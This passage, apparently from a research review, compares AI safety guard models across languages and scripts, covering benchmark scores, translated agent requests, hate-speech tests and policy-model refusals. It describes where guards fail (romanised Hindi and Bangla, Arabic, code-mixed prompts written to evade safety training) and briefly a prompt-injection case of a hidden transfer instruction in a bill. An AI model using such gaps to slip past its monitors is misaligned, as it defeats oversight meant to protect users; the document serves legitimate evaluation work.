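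The amount of safety data explains little of the difference in scores between languages. Korean has three times as much as French, but the smallest guard scores ten points lower in Korean. What the base model learned in pretraining may matter more. The test items also differ between languages, so comparing guards within a language (across a row) is safer than comparing languages (down a column).

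Some of the improvement could come from larger guards flagging more text. If most of the test items in a language are toxic, a guard that flags more gets a higher F1 there even if its comprehension is no better. The results in loose mode make this less likely to explain all of the improvement, because the 30 languages still gained 6.4 points, against 0.9 in English. But the scores in this mode were much lower, at 43.9 for the largest guard in those languages and 74.8 in English. Apparently even the 8-billion-parameter guard often detects a problem with a text in a rarer language but doesn't label it unsafe.

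Size made much less difference when Qwen3Guard judged answers. On a set of answers from the PolyGuard project, also in strict mode, English F1 was 75.7 for the smallest version, 79.3 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 78.4 for the 8-billion one. The average F1 for eight other languages, which the report doesn't list separately, was 72.8, 77.5 and 77.0, in the same order.

One reason is that the PolyGuard test covers only 17 languages, all with fairly plentiful text. This can't be the full explanation, because Arabic is in both tests and gained 12.7 points on RTP-LX but only 1.4 on the PolyGuard answers. The content of the tests probably matters more. Much of the PolyGuard material is translated from English safety data, so it consists largely of things an English speaker would write, in words a translation model can produce. Answers are also usually longer than prompts, which gives a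 guard more context. RTP-LX covers insults and hate speech, where a single unfamiliar word can determine the verdict.

RTP-LX is a good test of vocabulary for that reason, but a poor test of how a guard handles the requests a policy model would answer, because an insult doesn't ask the model to do anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard of the same name, leaves RTP-LX out of its evaluation on these grounds.

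### Large guards that fail in Arabic

The same RTP-LX results show that a large guard can still score very poorly in a major language. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, scores 93.9 in English, better than any version of Qwen3Guard, but only 17.3 in Arabic. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with less than a tenth of the parameters, scores 75.7 in Arabic.

WildGuard's safety data was in English, and its base model, from Mistral, may be weaker in Arabic than Qwen3. Comparing NVIDIA's NemoGuard with Meta's Llama Guard 3 separates these two causes better. Both have 8 billion parameters and, as Bansal and Mishra note, the same base model, Llama 3.1, so they started with the same ability in Arabic.

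| Guard | Parameters | English | Spanish | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7B | 93.9 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 95.4 | 78.1 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 8B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

NemoGuard loses 74 points between English and Arabic, while Llama Guard 3 loses about three. Llama Guard 3 does badly in English too, presumably because Meta's rules cover insults less, but it applies those rules almost equally well in Arabic. So the base model must have understood much of the Arabic, and NemoGuard's fine-tuning failed to connect that understanding to its labels. This is not strictly a knowledge gap as defined so far, but it affects Arabic-speaking users in much the same way. It is also easier to fix, since the developer can keep the base model and only needs to add Arabic safety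 examples.

### Tests where size makes little difference

Several results suggest that a guard's size hardly matters. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues report in *GLiGuard* (2026) that their 0.3-billion-parameter guard averaged 87.7 on five sets of English prompts. The best competitor, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 89.4, while Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, averaged 69.6. HaloGuard's smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 90.9 on seven such sets, ahead of every larger guard in the comparison except HaloGuard's 4-billion-parameter version, which averaged 92.1.

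*UniGuard* describes an improvement that took even fewer resources. Its developers further trained the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single request, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. F1 on three tests with unfamiliar formats rose by 45 points on average, and on one of them the guard nearly matched GPT-5.2. A thousand cases can't have taught it many new words, so it must already have understood most of the test material and failed because of the format.

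*TRACE* provides the main opposing evidence. It tested guards, including five families with both a small and a large version, on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese.

| Guard family | Smaller version | F1 | Larger version | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.4 | 8B | 73.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 49.4 | 9B | 60.5 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.5 | 8B | 91.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.5 | 8B | 88.4 |
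| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2 | 8B | 88.3 |

In every family, the larger version scored higher, by margins ranging from almost nothing to 25 points. The gain was largest where the smaller version scored poorly. Scores often differ more between developers than between sizes. Three guards with 0.6 billion parameters or fewer outscored the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma by more than 20 points, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5, below its 8-billion-parameter predecessor. On another English test, the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 outscored the larger ones (Young, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*).

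These tests provide little evidence for or against a knowledge gap, because they contain little that a small guard would fail to understand. They are in English, or in English and Chinese, and mostly use standard vocabulary. *TRACE* shows that size can improve a guard's judgement, but unfamiliar words are surely not why the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard lost 25 points.

The English benchmarks may also leave little room for a better guard to score higher. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases where their guard disagreed with the benchmark labels. They judged the label wrong in about half of them, and in 77% of the cases where the guard had supposedly missed a harmful prompt. One prompt labelled harmful asked for a joke about men. After they corrected the labels, the miss rates of the 0.8- and 4-billion-parameter versions were 3.1% and 3.4%. Developers tend to be generous when they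 grade their own guard by their own rules, so the true share of wrong labels may be lower. Still, if many of the remaining errors are disputed labels like this one, a larger vocabulary would not improve a guard's score on them.

Increasing ShieldGemma's size from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised its scores in other languages but barely changed them in English, so English tests alone would miss the improvement. Its average on the English prompt benchmarks was 70.4 at 9 billion parameters and 70.0 at 27 billion. On RTP-LX, its English score went from 75.8 to 76.1, while its average in the 30 other languages rose from 51.6 to 58.2 and its Arabic score from 50.9 to 59.8. Qwen3Guard, from a different developer, shows the same pattern at smaller sizes.

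### Carrying safety training from one language to another

A guard can learn to flag harm in a language without seeing any safety examples in it. Bansal and Mishra relied on this when they trained their guards on 13 languages to cover 100. They started from XLM-R, an encoder that Meta had pretrained on text in 100 languages. XLM-R tends to produce similar activations for sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. If the guard learns from Hindi examples during fine-tuning that a region of these activations means "unsafe", a Marathi sentence with the same meaning should fall in the same region.

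To choose the 13 languages, the researchers translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's activations for each one. An algorithm then sorted the languages into eight clusters by similarity. From each cluster, the researchers picked one or two languages with plenty of text, such as Hindi and Tamil, and translated 30,000 English safety examples into them.

The larger guard, with about 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 86.3 in English over six test sets. In eleven languages outside its safety training, its averages ranged from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese). XLM-R's tokenizer may have helped. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) found that two newer tokenizers, including Gemma 3's, used 10% more tokens than XLM-R's on Wikipedia text in many languages.

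In a second experiment, Bansal and Mishra tested how far training transfers across languages. They trained guards on Chinese alone, Hindi alone, or both, then tested each guard on six languages from either cluster.

| Training language | F1 in Indic languages | F1 in East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese and Hindi | 87.6 | 87.4 |

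Training on a language from the same cluster works only slightly better. A guard whose safety training was only in Chinese still scored 82.7 in Indic languages. Most of the ability evidently comes from the pretraining all these guards share.

Training on a related language can even work better than training on the target language itself. For Sindhi, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.1, and one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. The Sindhi examples were machine translations, and XLM-R was probably trained on far less Sindhi than Hindi, so the Hindi examples may have been easier to learn from. For Assamese, training on the language itself scored higher, by less than a point.

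These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. All the non-English tests in these comparisons are machine translations of English ones, so they contain no local slang and few local references. On some of the tests, a guard can also score higher just by flagging more. HarmBench has only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get full marks. The smaller CREST guard scores 80.9 on it in English and 91.5 in Javanese, which corresponds to a recall of about 68% and 84%. The guard is unlikely to understand Javanese better than English, and on the Aegis test set, which also contains harmless items, it scores lower in Javanese (80.2) than in English (84.2).

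The smaller guard scored 69.4 and the larger one 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test of cultural harms that was not translated. Bansal and Mishra accept this as a sign of what translated data leaves out. A guard can transfer a judgement between languages only if its base model already represents the meaning being judged. On this test, doubling the guard's size did not make up for meanings the base model had never learned.

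### Translating only the harmful examples

Translated safety data can also teach a guard to treat a script itself as evidence of harm. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so nearly every training text in a non-Latin script was unsafe. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

This guard would have looked excellent in Chinese on a test set of harmful prompts. Only harmless Chinese text revealed the problem. The guard had learned the same kind of shortcut that Karne's guard learned when all its indirect examples had the same label.

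To address this, the developers translated examples in pairs. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary, such as a question about how investigators recognise arson, and translated both into 46 languages. As a result, neither script nor topic predicts the label.

This worked only in part. In the developers' multilingual test, the 0.8-billion-parameter guard flagged 16% of harmless prompts in a mostly European group of languages, but 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. The 4-billion-parameter version still flagged 61% and 53%. It also missed more harmful prompts in both groups, so part of the improvement came from flagging fewer prompts overall rather than from better knowledge. F1 in the Indic languages rose only from 66.2 to 67.0.

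*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to thin safety data rather than size, because harmful examples make up only 29% of the Indic data, against 45% of the English. This explanation doesn't fit the other groups, since the guard does much better in the European group and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the share is even lower (27% and 25%). A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a guard flag too little, not too much. Poor translations or weak coverage in the base model seem at least as likely. The fivefold increase in size does show that more parameters alone won't fix the problem.

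The translations are hard to check in the languages that most need checking. A language model was supposed to confirm that each translation of a harmful text kept its meaning, but in a trial with Amharic it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. More than a quarter of one translation model's Yoruba output had been repetitive nonsense.

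Translation also narrows the vocabulary that reaches the guard. Language models tend to turn slang into formal prose, so HaloGuard's developers instructed the translator to name each text's tone before translating it, and to keep that tone. They also instructed it to write Hindi in Devanagari, never in Latin letters. This keeps the data clean but leaves no romanised Hindi in HaloGuard's translated safety data. The guard has to rely on what its base model learned about romanised Hindi in pretraining, unless someone fine-tunes it again for the region.

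## How guard verdicts change with language and script

A guard's scores in two languages are hard to compare because the test items usually differ too. Two teams worked around this in October 2026, one by translating only one part of each test item and the other by comparing guards with native speakers who had judged the same messages.

### Translating only the user's request

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested guards that check an AI agent's actions one at a time. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, consists of 1,220 steps from records of agents doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. At each step, the guard reads the user's request, everything the agent has done so far and the action it proposes next, then allows or blocks it. The guard should block the action at 352 of the steps. The usual danger in these tasks is prompt injection,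 where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

The researchers translated the users' 58 different requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else unchanged, including the labels. If a guard allows an action when the request is in English but blocks it when the request is in Turkish, the cause is either the translation or the guard's inconsistency.

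To measure inconsistency, the researchers ran a placebo version of each request that differed only in its spacing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which usage limits kept out of the translated runs, changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo, but most guards changed far fewer. The researchers subtracted each guard's placebo rate from the rate at which translation changed its verdicts. They also reworded the requests in English in six ways, such as adding typing errors or making them wordier and more polite, to see whether any rewording would have the same effect as translation.

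The 19 guards were 14 general language models instructed to act as guards, four guards built for agents, and a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that did not receive the user's request. The table covers the guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, except one that blocked very few steps even in English. It shows, in percentage points, how much more often verdicts changed under translation than under the placebo.

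| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four guards built for agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The effect grows as the language gets rarer. In Amharic, it is 4.4 points, or about 54 extra changed verdicts out of 1,220. Script may also contribute, since Amharic is the only one of the five languages not written in Latin letters. Rewording the requests in English had less effect, and moved no general model more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. ShieldAgent, the most sensitive of the guards built for agents, moved 3.5 points under English rewording and 7.7 under translation.

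A changed verdict can be an improvement. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in the other languages, with no clear loss of recall. The next table therefore shows changes in the two kinds of error separately for some of the general models, in percentage points.

| Model | Recall in English | Change in Amharic | False-positive rate in English | Change in Amharic |
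|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 98.9% | +0.6 | 37.1% | +0.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4% | +1.4 | 26.2% | +2.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −7.4 | 17.2% | −1.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0 | 30.3% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 0 | 35.0% | +0.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | +1.7 | 33.8% | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0 | 1.2% | 0 |

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest losses, from 3.1 points in German to 7.4 in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept their recall, but most of them blocked more harmless steps. The frontier models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant change in either error rate, though the researchers tested Claude only in German, French and Turkish.

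It isn't clear that size protects recall. Apart from Llama 4 Maverick, the larger guards all caught at least 97% of unsafe steps in English, but most of the open ones also blocked about a third of the harmless steps. A guard that blocks so readily can become less sure of an unsafe step and still block it. The two guards below 10 billion parameters with similarly high recall, Qwen 3.5 4B and AgentDoG, didn't lose recall either. Llama 4 Maverick is the only real test of size here, because it caught only 91% of unsafe steps in English. It still had no significant loss of recall.

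A few requests caused many of the changes. When the researchers translated a request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris into Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the request's 26 steps to blocking 92%. Those changed verdicts, about 21 in all, made up nearly a fifth of TS-Guard's changes in Turkish. The confidence intervals treat the 589 agent records as independent, but the records come from only 58 requests, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that the intervals are probably too narrow. A shift of one or two percentage points in one guard therefore means little. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so two language models checked those translations. Both authors work for Kontext, apparently a security company, and may have a commercial interest in showing that existing guards fail.

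### The guard that didn't need the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard in the study, gave the same verdict with and without the user's request in all 3,660 comparisons (1,220 steps, three runs each). Translating the request would therefore have been very unlikely to change its verdicts.

The record of the agent's earlier steps evidently contained everything Gemini needed. If an agent opens a bill, finds a hidden instruction to send money to an unfamiliar account, and proposes the transfer, the guard can detect the problem without the user's request. In about 60% of the steps, the record also restated most of the request in English.

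LinguaGuardBench is a weak test of how well a guard understands Amharic, because a guard that couldn't read Amharic could still have got nearly every verdict right. The small guards failed because they reacted to unfamiliar text they could have ignored, not because they lacked information the task required.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest two reasons why the language of a request can change a guard's verdict. TS-Guard changed more verdicts on steps where the record restated the request in English (4.1 points above placebo, against 2.4 elsewhere), perhaps because the two versions no longer seemed to match. AgentDoG showed the opposite pattern, with 2.4 points on those steps and 7.2 on the others, which could mean that it treats a foreign-language request as suspicious in itself. Both explanations are tentative. The researchers had predicted only the AgentDoG pattern, and worked out the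 explanation for TS-Guard after seeing the results.

Some guards need to read the user's request. A chatbot's guard may have nothing else to judge, and an agent's guard needs the request when the danger depends on what the user wanted. For example, a transfer of 900 euros to a new landlord is fine if the user asked for it and theft if an attacker did. The record may look much the same in both cases, so a guard that can't read the request has to guess which one it is seeing.

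### Hate speech in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested whether guards understand the message itself. They used two public collections of short statements, HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, which native speakers wrote or validated in eleven languages. For each language they took about 140 hateful statements that contain no slur, swear word or explicit insult. They compared these with harmless statements that look like hate, such as ones that quote a hateful remark to reject it, so alarming words are a poor guide to which statements are hateful.

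The five systems were a list of offensive words, an open toxicity classifier, the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3Guard, and the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard. The researchers compared them with the individual annotators who had labelled the same statements when the collections were built. For each language, the researchers calculated the annotators' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful statements and the share of harmless statements they labelled correctly. For yes-or-no judgements, balanced accuracy equals the AUC, so it can be compared with the systems' AUC scores.

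| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Average of nine languages | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
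| Romanised Hindi | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Moving from the small guard to either larger one raised the average AUC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic and romanised Hindi it made almost no difference, and all three guards stayed close to guessing, so performance varied more between languages with the larger guards. The statements were readable, since native speakers did well on them.

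The Arabic result differs from the one on RTP-LX, where the same increase in Qwen3Guard's size added 12.7 points of F1. RTP-LX contains many open insults, whereas here the guard has to work out what a politely worded sentence implies. Translated requests make Arabic look even easier. The smaller guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* flagged 22.9% of harmless requests in Arabic script and missed 2.0% of harmful ones, compared with 22.1% and 0.3% in English. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a later guard that screens answers, lists Hindi and Thai as its remaining weak spots, but not Arabic. An operator with only these tests would think that guards had few problems left with Arabic.

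A developer's list of supported languages isn't much help either. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained the guard in *PolyGuard* on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi.

The five systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless statements hateful. The guards did well in French mainly because the labels are contested.

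The test is somewhat unfair because developers built the guards to judge requests to a chatbot, so a guard might pass a hateful remark even if it understands it. That could lower the scores in every language, but it doesn't explain why two languages score so much lower than the rest. The statements also differ between languages, so some of the gap could come from how people wrote them.

Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. Harding co-founded the company, and Kingston advises it. Their paper argues for the kind of behaviour-based detection Tuteliq works on, but they didn't test that approach or any Tuteliq product. The systems they tested are all open, so others can repeat the work.

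### Few false alarms, many misses

The next table gives both error rates on the same statements, at each guard's usual setting.

| Guard | Error | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Harmless flagged | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% |
| | Hate missed | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| | Hate missed | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
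| PolyGuard 7B | Harmless flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| | Hate missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

All three guards raised fewer false alarms in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed more hate. Counting only false alarms would therefore make these users appear to get the best treatment. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 23% of the hateful statements and 20% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so it matched nothing in Latin letters, and both its false-positive rate and its recall were zero.

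Counting only misses can also mislead. PolyGuard caught 84% of the hate in Arabic, but it also flagged 69% of the harmless statements, a higher share than in any other language. The same guard gave Arabic speakers more false alarms and less protection than it gave English speakers, and no change of threshold would fix both.

Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. They found that averages often hide differences between languages, and they call for safety tests to report results for each language and to include false positives alongside misses. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks, so the shortage of safety benchmarks for these languages isn't simply due to a lack of people who can write test items.

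### How much of a gap is noise

A report with results for each language will always have a worst language, even if the guard serves them all equally well. Suppose a guard has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a team tests it on 100 cases per language. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100). The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the team should expect a gap of about 9.2 points between the best and worst languages. Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure by simulation. The table shows their results for other test sizes.

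| Cases per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Adding languages makes the expected gap larger, and a team needs four times as many cases to halve it.

An interval around such a figure usually comes from a bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random many times and measures how much the result varies. This works badly for the best rate minus the worst, which can't be negative, so the 95% interval never included zero when the true gap was zero, and it included the true gap only 64 to 76% of the time when that gap was 10 points.

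Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test to estimate how large a gap to expect between languages if language made no difference. They pool the verdicts from all the languages, shuffle them between languages at random and measure the gap, then repeat this thousands of times and take the average. Cases made from the same sentence template have to stay together in each shuffle, because a guard that misreads one will probably misread the others. The hateful statements came from only about 20 templates per language, which made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases.

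The gaps in missed hate were too large to be due to chance. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's miss rate was 68.6 points higher in romanised Hindi than in English, where chance would give a gap of 23.5. With Hindi excluded, the gap was still 54.9 points, compared with 20.1 expected by chance. This guard's gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, and chance would give 11.6, so its low false-alarm rate in romanised Hindi may be luck. PolyGuard's false alarms also varied no more than chance would produce, but the smallest Qwen3Guard's gap in false alarms came entirely from romanised Hindi.

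Sabadin and colleagues suggest testing about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 percentage points higher than the others, and about 800 for a difference of 5 points. Each kind of error needs its own cases, so detecting a 10-point difference in both takes about 200 harmful and 200 harmless cases per language. These numbers assume that the other languages have an error rate of 10%. At 30%, a team would need roughly twice as many cases because the results vary more.

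Recall on answered requests counts only the harmful cases that the policy model answers, so a team that needs 200 of them must start with many more.

### The same requests in two scripts

Multilingual HateCheck has Hindi only in Latin letters, so we can't tell from its results whether the guards struggled with the language or the script. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for Bangla, which has roughly 250 million speakers. Each of its 2,049 test prompts appears in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. IndicGuard is a 4-billion-parameter guard for Indian languages.

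| Guard | Error | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Unsafe missed | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| | Harmless flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | Unsafe missed | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| | Harmless flagged | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard (4B) | Unsafe missed | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| | Harmless flagged | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

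Changing only the script roughly doubled the share of unsafe prompts that PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed. Llama Guard 3 seems to have done better with Latin letters only if one ignores its false alarms, which rose from 1% to nearly 20%.

Some guards may deliberately pass the unsafe prompts that are merely offensive, but the drop is just as clear in the most serious category. There, PolyGuard's recall fell from 84% to 56%, and IndicGuard's from 84% to 49%.

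Romanised Bangla is difficult to classify partly because it has no standard spelling and merges sounds that the Bangla alphabet keeps apart, such as several consonants that people all write as "s". A model can learn to cope with this. Kabir and colleagues asked six language models to classify the same prompts, and Gemma 4 31B let through 47% of the unsafe ones in Bangla script and 49% in Latin letters. The share rose from 50% to 61% for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, and from 49% to 88% for Command A+. Size doesn't explain these differences, so they more likely come from how much romanised text was in each model's training data.

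Safety training in Bangla script hardly helped with prompts in Latin letters, and vice versa. A small encoder trained only on labelled prompts in Bangla script had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on four levels of severity) of 87.2 in that script and 39.4 in Latin letters. When trained only on Latin letters, it scored 80.2 in Latin letters and 44.7 in Bangla script. Training on all three forms gave 84 or more on each.

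By comparison, the guard that Bansal and Mishra trained only on Chinese still scored an F1 of 82.7 in Indic languages. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is so large that switching scripts within one language was probably harder for these guards than switching languages. This is surprising because the encoder's pretraining data included romanised text with its original, which evidently wasn't enough to make the encoder treat the two forms alike.

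BanglaShield, the trained encoder, missed no more than 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but it would probably do worse on real traffic. Of the 698 harmless test prompts, 576 were product complaints that the researchers had turned into customer-service questions with fixed templates, and the training data contained many more like them. A classifier could do very well just by recognising complaints. This doesn't affect the comparison between scripts, since each prompt appears in both. However, a language model produced the romanised text used in that comparison, and nobody checked it by hand. People's own spelling may be more varied and harder for a guard to classify.

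### Messages that mix languages

Many people mix two languages in one sentence. In the Bangla test, this raised the guards' misses by only 2 to 3 points, which suggests that it matters much less than a change of script. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared English prompts from the Aegis test set with fully translated and mixed versions. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Guard | English | Fully translated | Mixed |
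|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |

Mixed text usually scored between English and a full translation, probably because it still contains some words the guard knows. A few of those words may be enough for the guard to recognize a harmful request.

This protection can disappear when the words that reveal the harm are in the other language. On a second set of prompts, which other researchers wrote in mixed languages to get past models' safety training, MD-Judge's score fell from 91 in English to 50, and PolyGuard's fell from 94 to 89. Llama Guard 3's score stayed at about 80.

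The amount of mixing may matter too. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on language mixing, cites evidence that models become less safe as mixing increases. Kabir and colleagues found no such trend, but nearly all their mixed prompts had close to 40% of their words replaced, so their test could hardly have detected one. They also swapped words without regard to grammar and left the remaining Bangla in its own script. People who mix Bangla and English online often type both in Latin letters, which would combine mixing with the harder problem of romanized Bangla.

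Prompts in which people mixed languages themselves are better evidence, but few tests use them. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South wrote prompts intended to make image generators produce harmful pictures. The researchers ran the guard ShieldGemma on the mixed-language prompts and on versions with the non-English parts machine-translated into English. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of the prompts in English but not in their mixed form. That is more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English, since it flagged fewer than 10% in either version. Some of these differences may come from the machine translation, which can make a prompt blunter than the original.

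## Whether the policy model is dangerous in languages the guard reads badly

A guard that can't read a language leaves a dangerous gap only if the policy model can help a wrongdoer in that language. The risk plausibly rises and then falls as a model gets better at a language. If the model handles the language badly, its answers are useless. If it writes the language well but has had little safety training in it, it often answers harmful requests. If its language skills and safety training are both strong, it understands harmful requests and refuses most of them. If this is right, a guard needs the most coverage in the middle group rather than the rarest languages. The evidence supports parts of this pattern, but an operator can't predict a model's riskiest languages from how much text exists in them.

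### The early findings, and newer models

The worry began with low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 complied with most harmful requests in these languages, but with few in languages with plenty of text. Studies from 2024 found the same weakness in other models. One of them also found that models followed instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, so some replies that weren't refusals may have been of little use.

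Newer models refuse far more often. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and in African languages. They sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and deflections. A deflection neither helps nor refuses, typically because the model seems not to have understood the request. The table shows three generations of OpenAI models, with averages over six African languages.

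| Model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in African languages | Refusals in African languages | Deflections in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 60.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 83.1% | 7.6% |

GPT-3.5 deflected so many requests in the African languages that it looks equally unsafe in them and in English. If we exclude deflections, 68% of its replies were harmful in the African languages and 41% in English. GPT-5.2 is better at the African languages and also much safer in them. On the same measure, 10% of its replies were harmful in those languages and 6% in English.

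### Splitting an unsafe reply into its causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of the general pattern in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most at several levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts from the MultiJail benchmark ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers graded 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97%.

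A plain failure rate mixes up several causes. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to tell a student's ability apart from the difficulty of the questions. Their model gives the chance that a reply is safe:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols have these meanings:

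| Symbol | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language |
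| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English. Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. The chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the chance in Swahili is σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%, although the model is almost as safe in Swahili as in English on other prompts.

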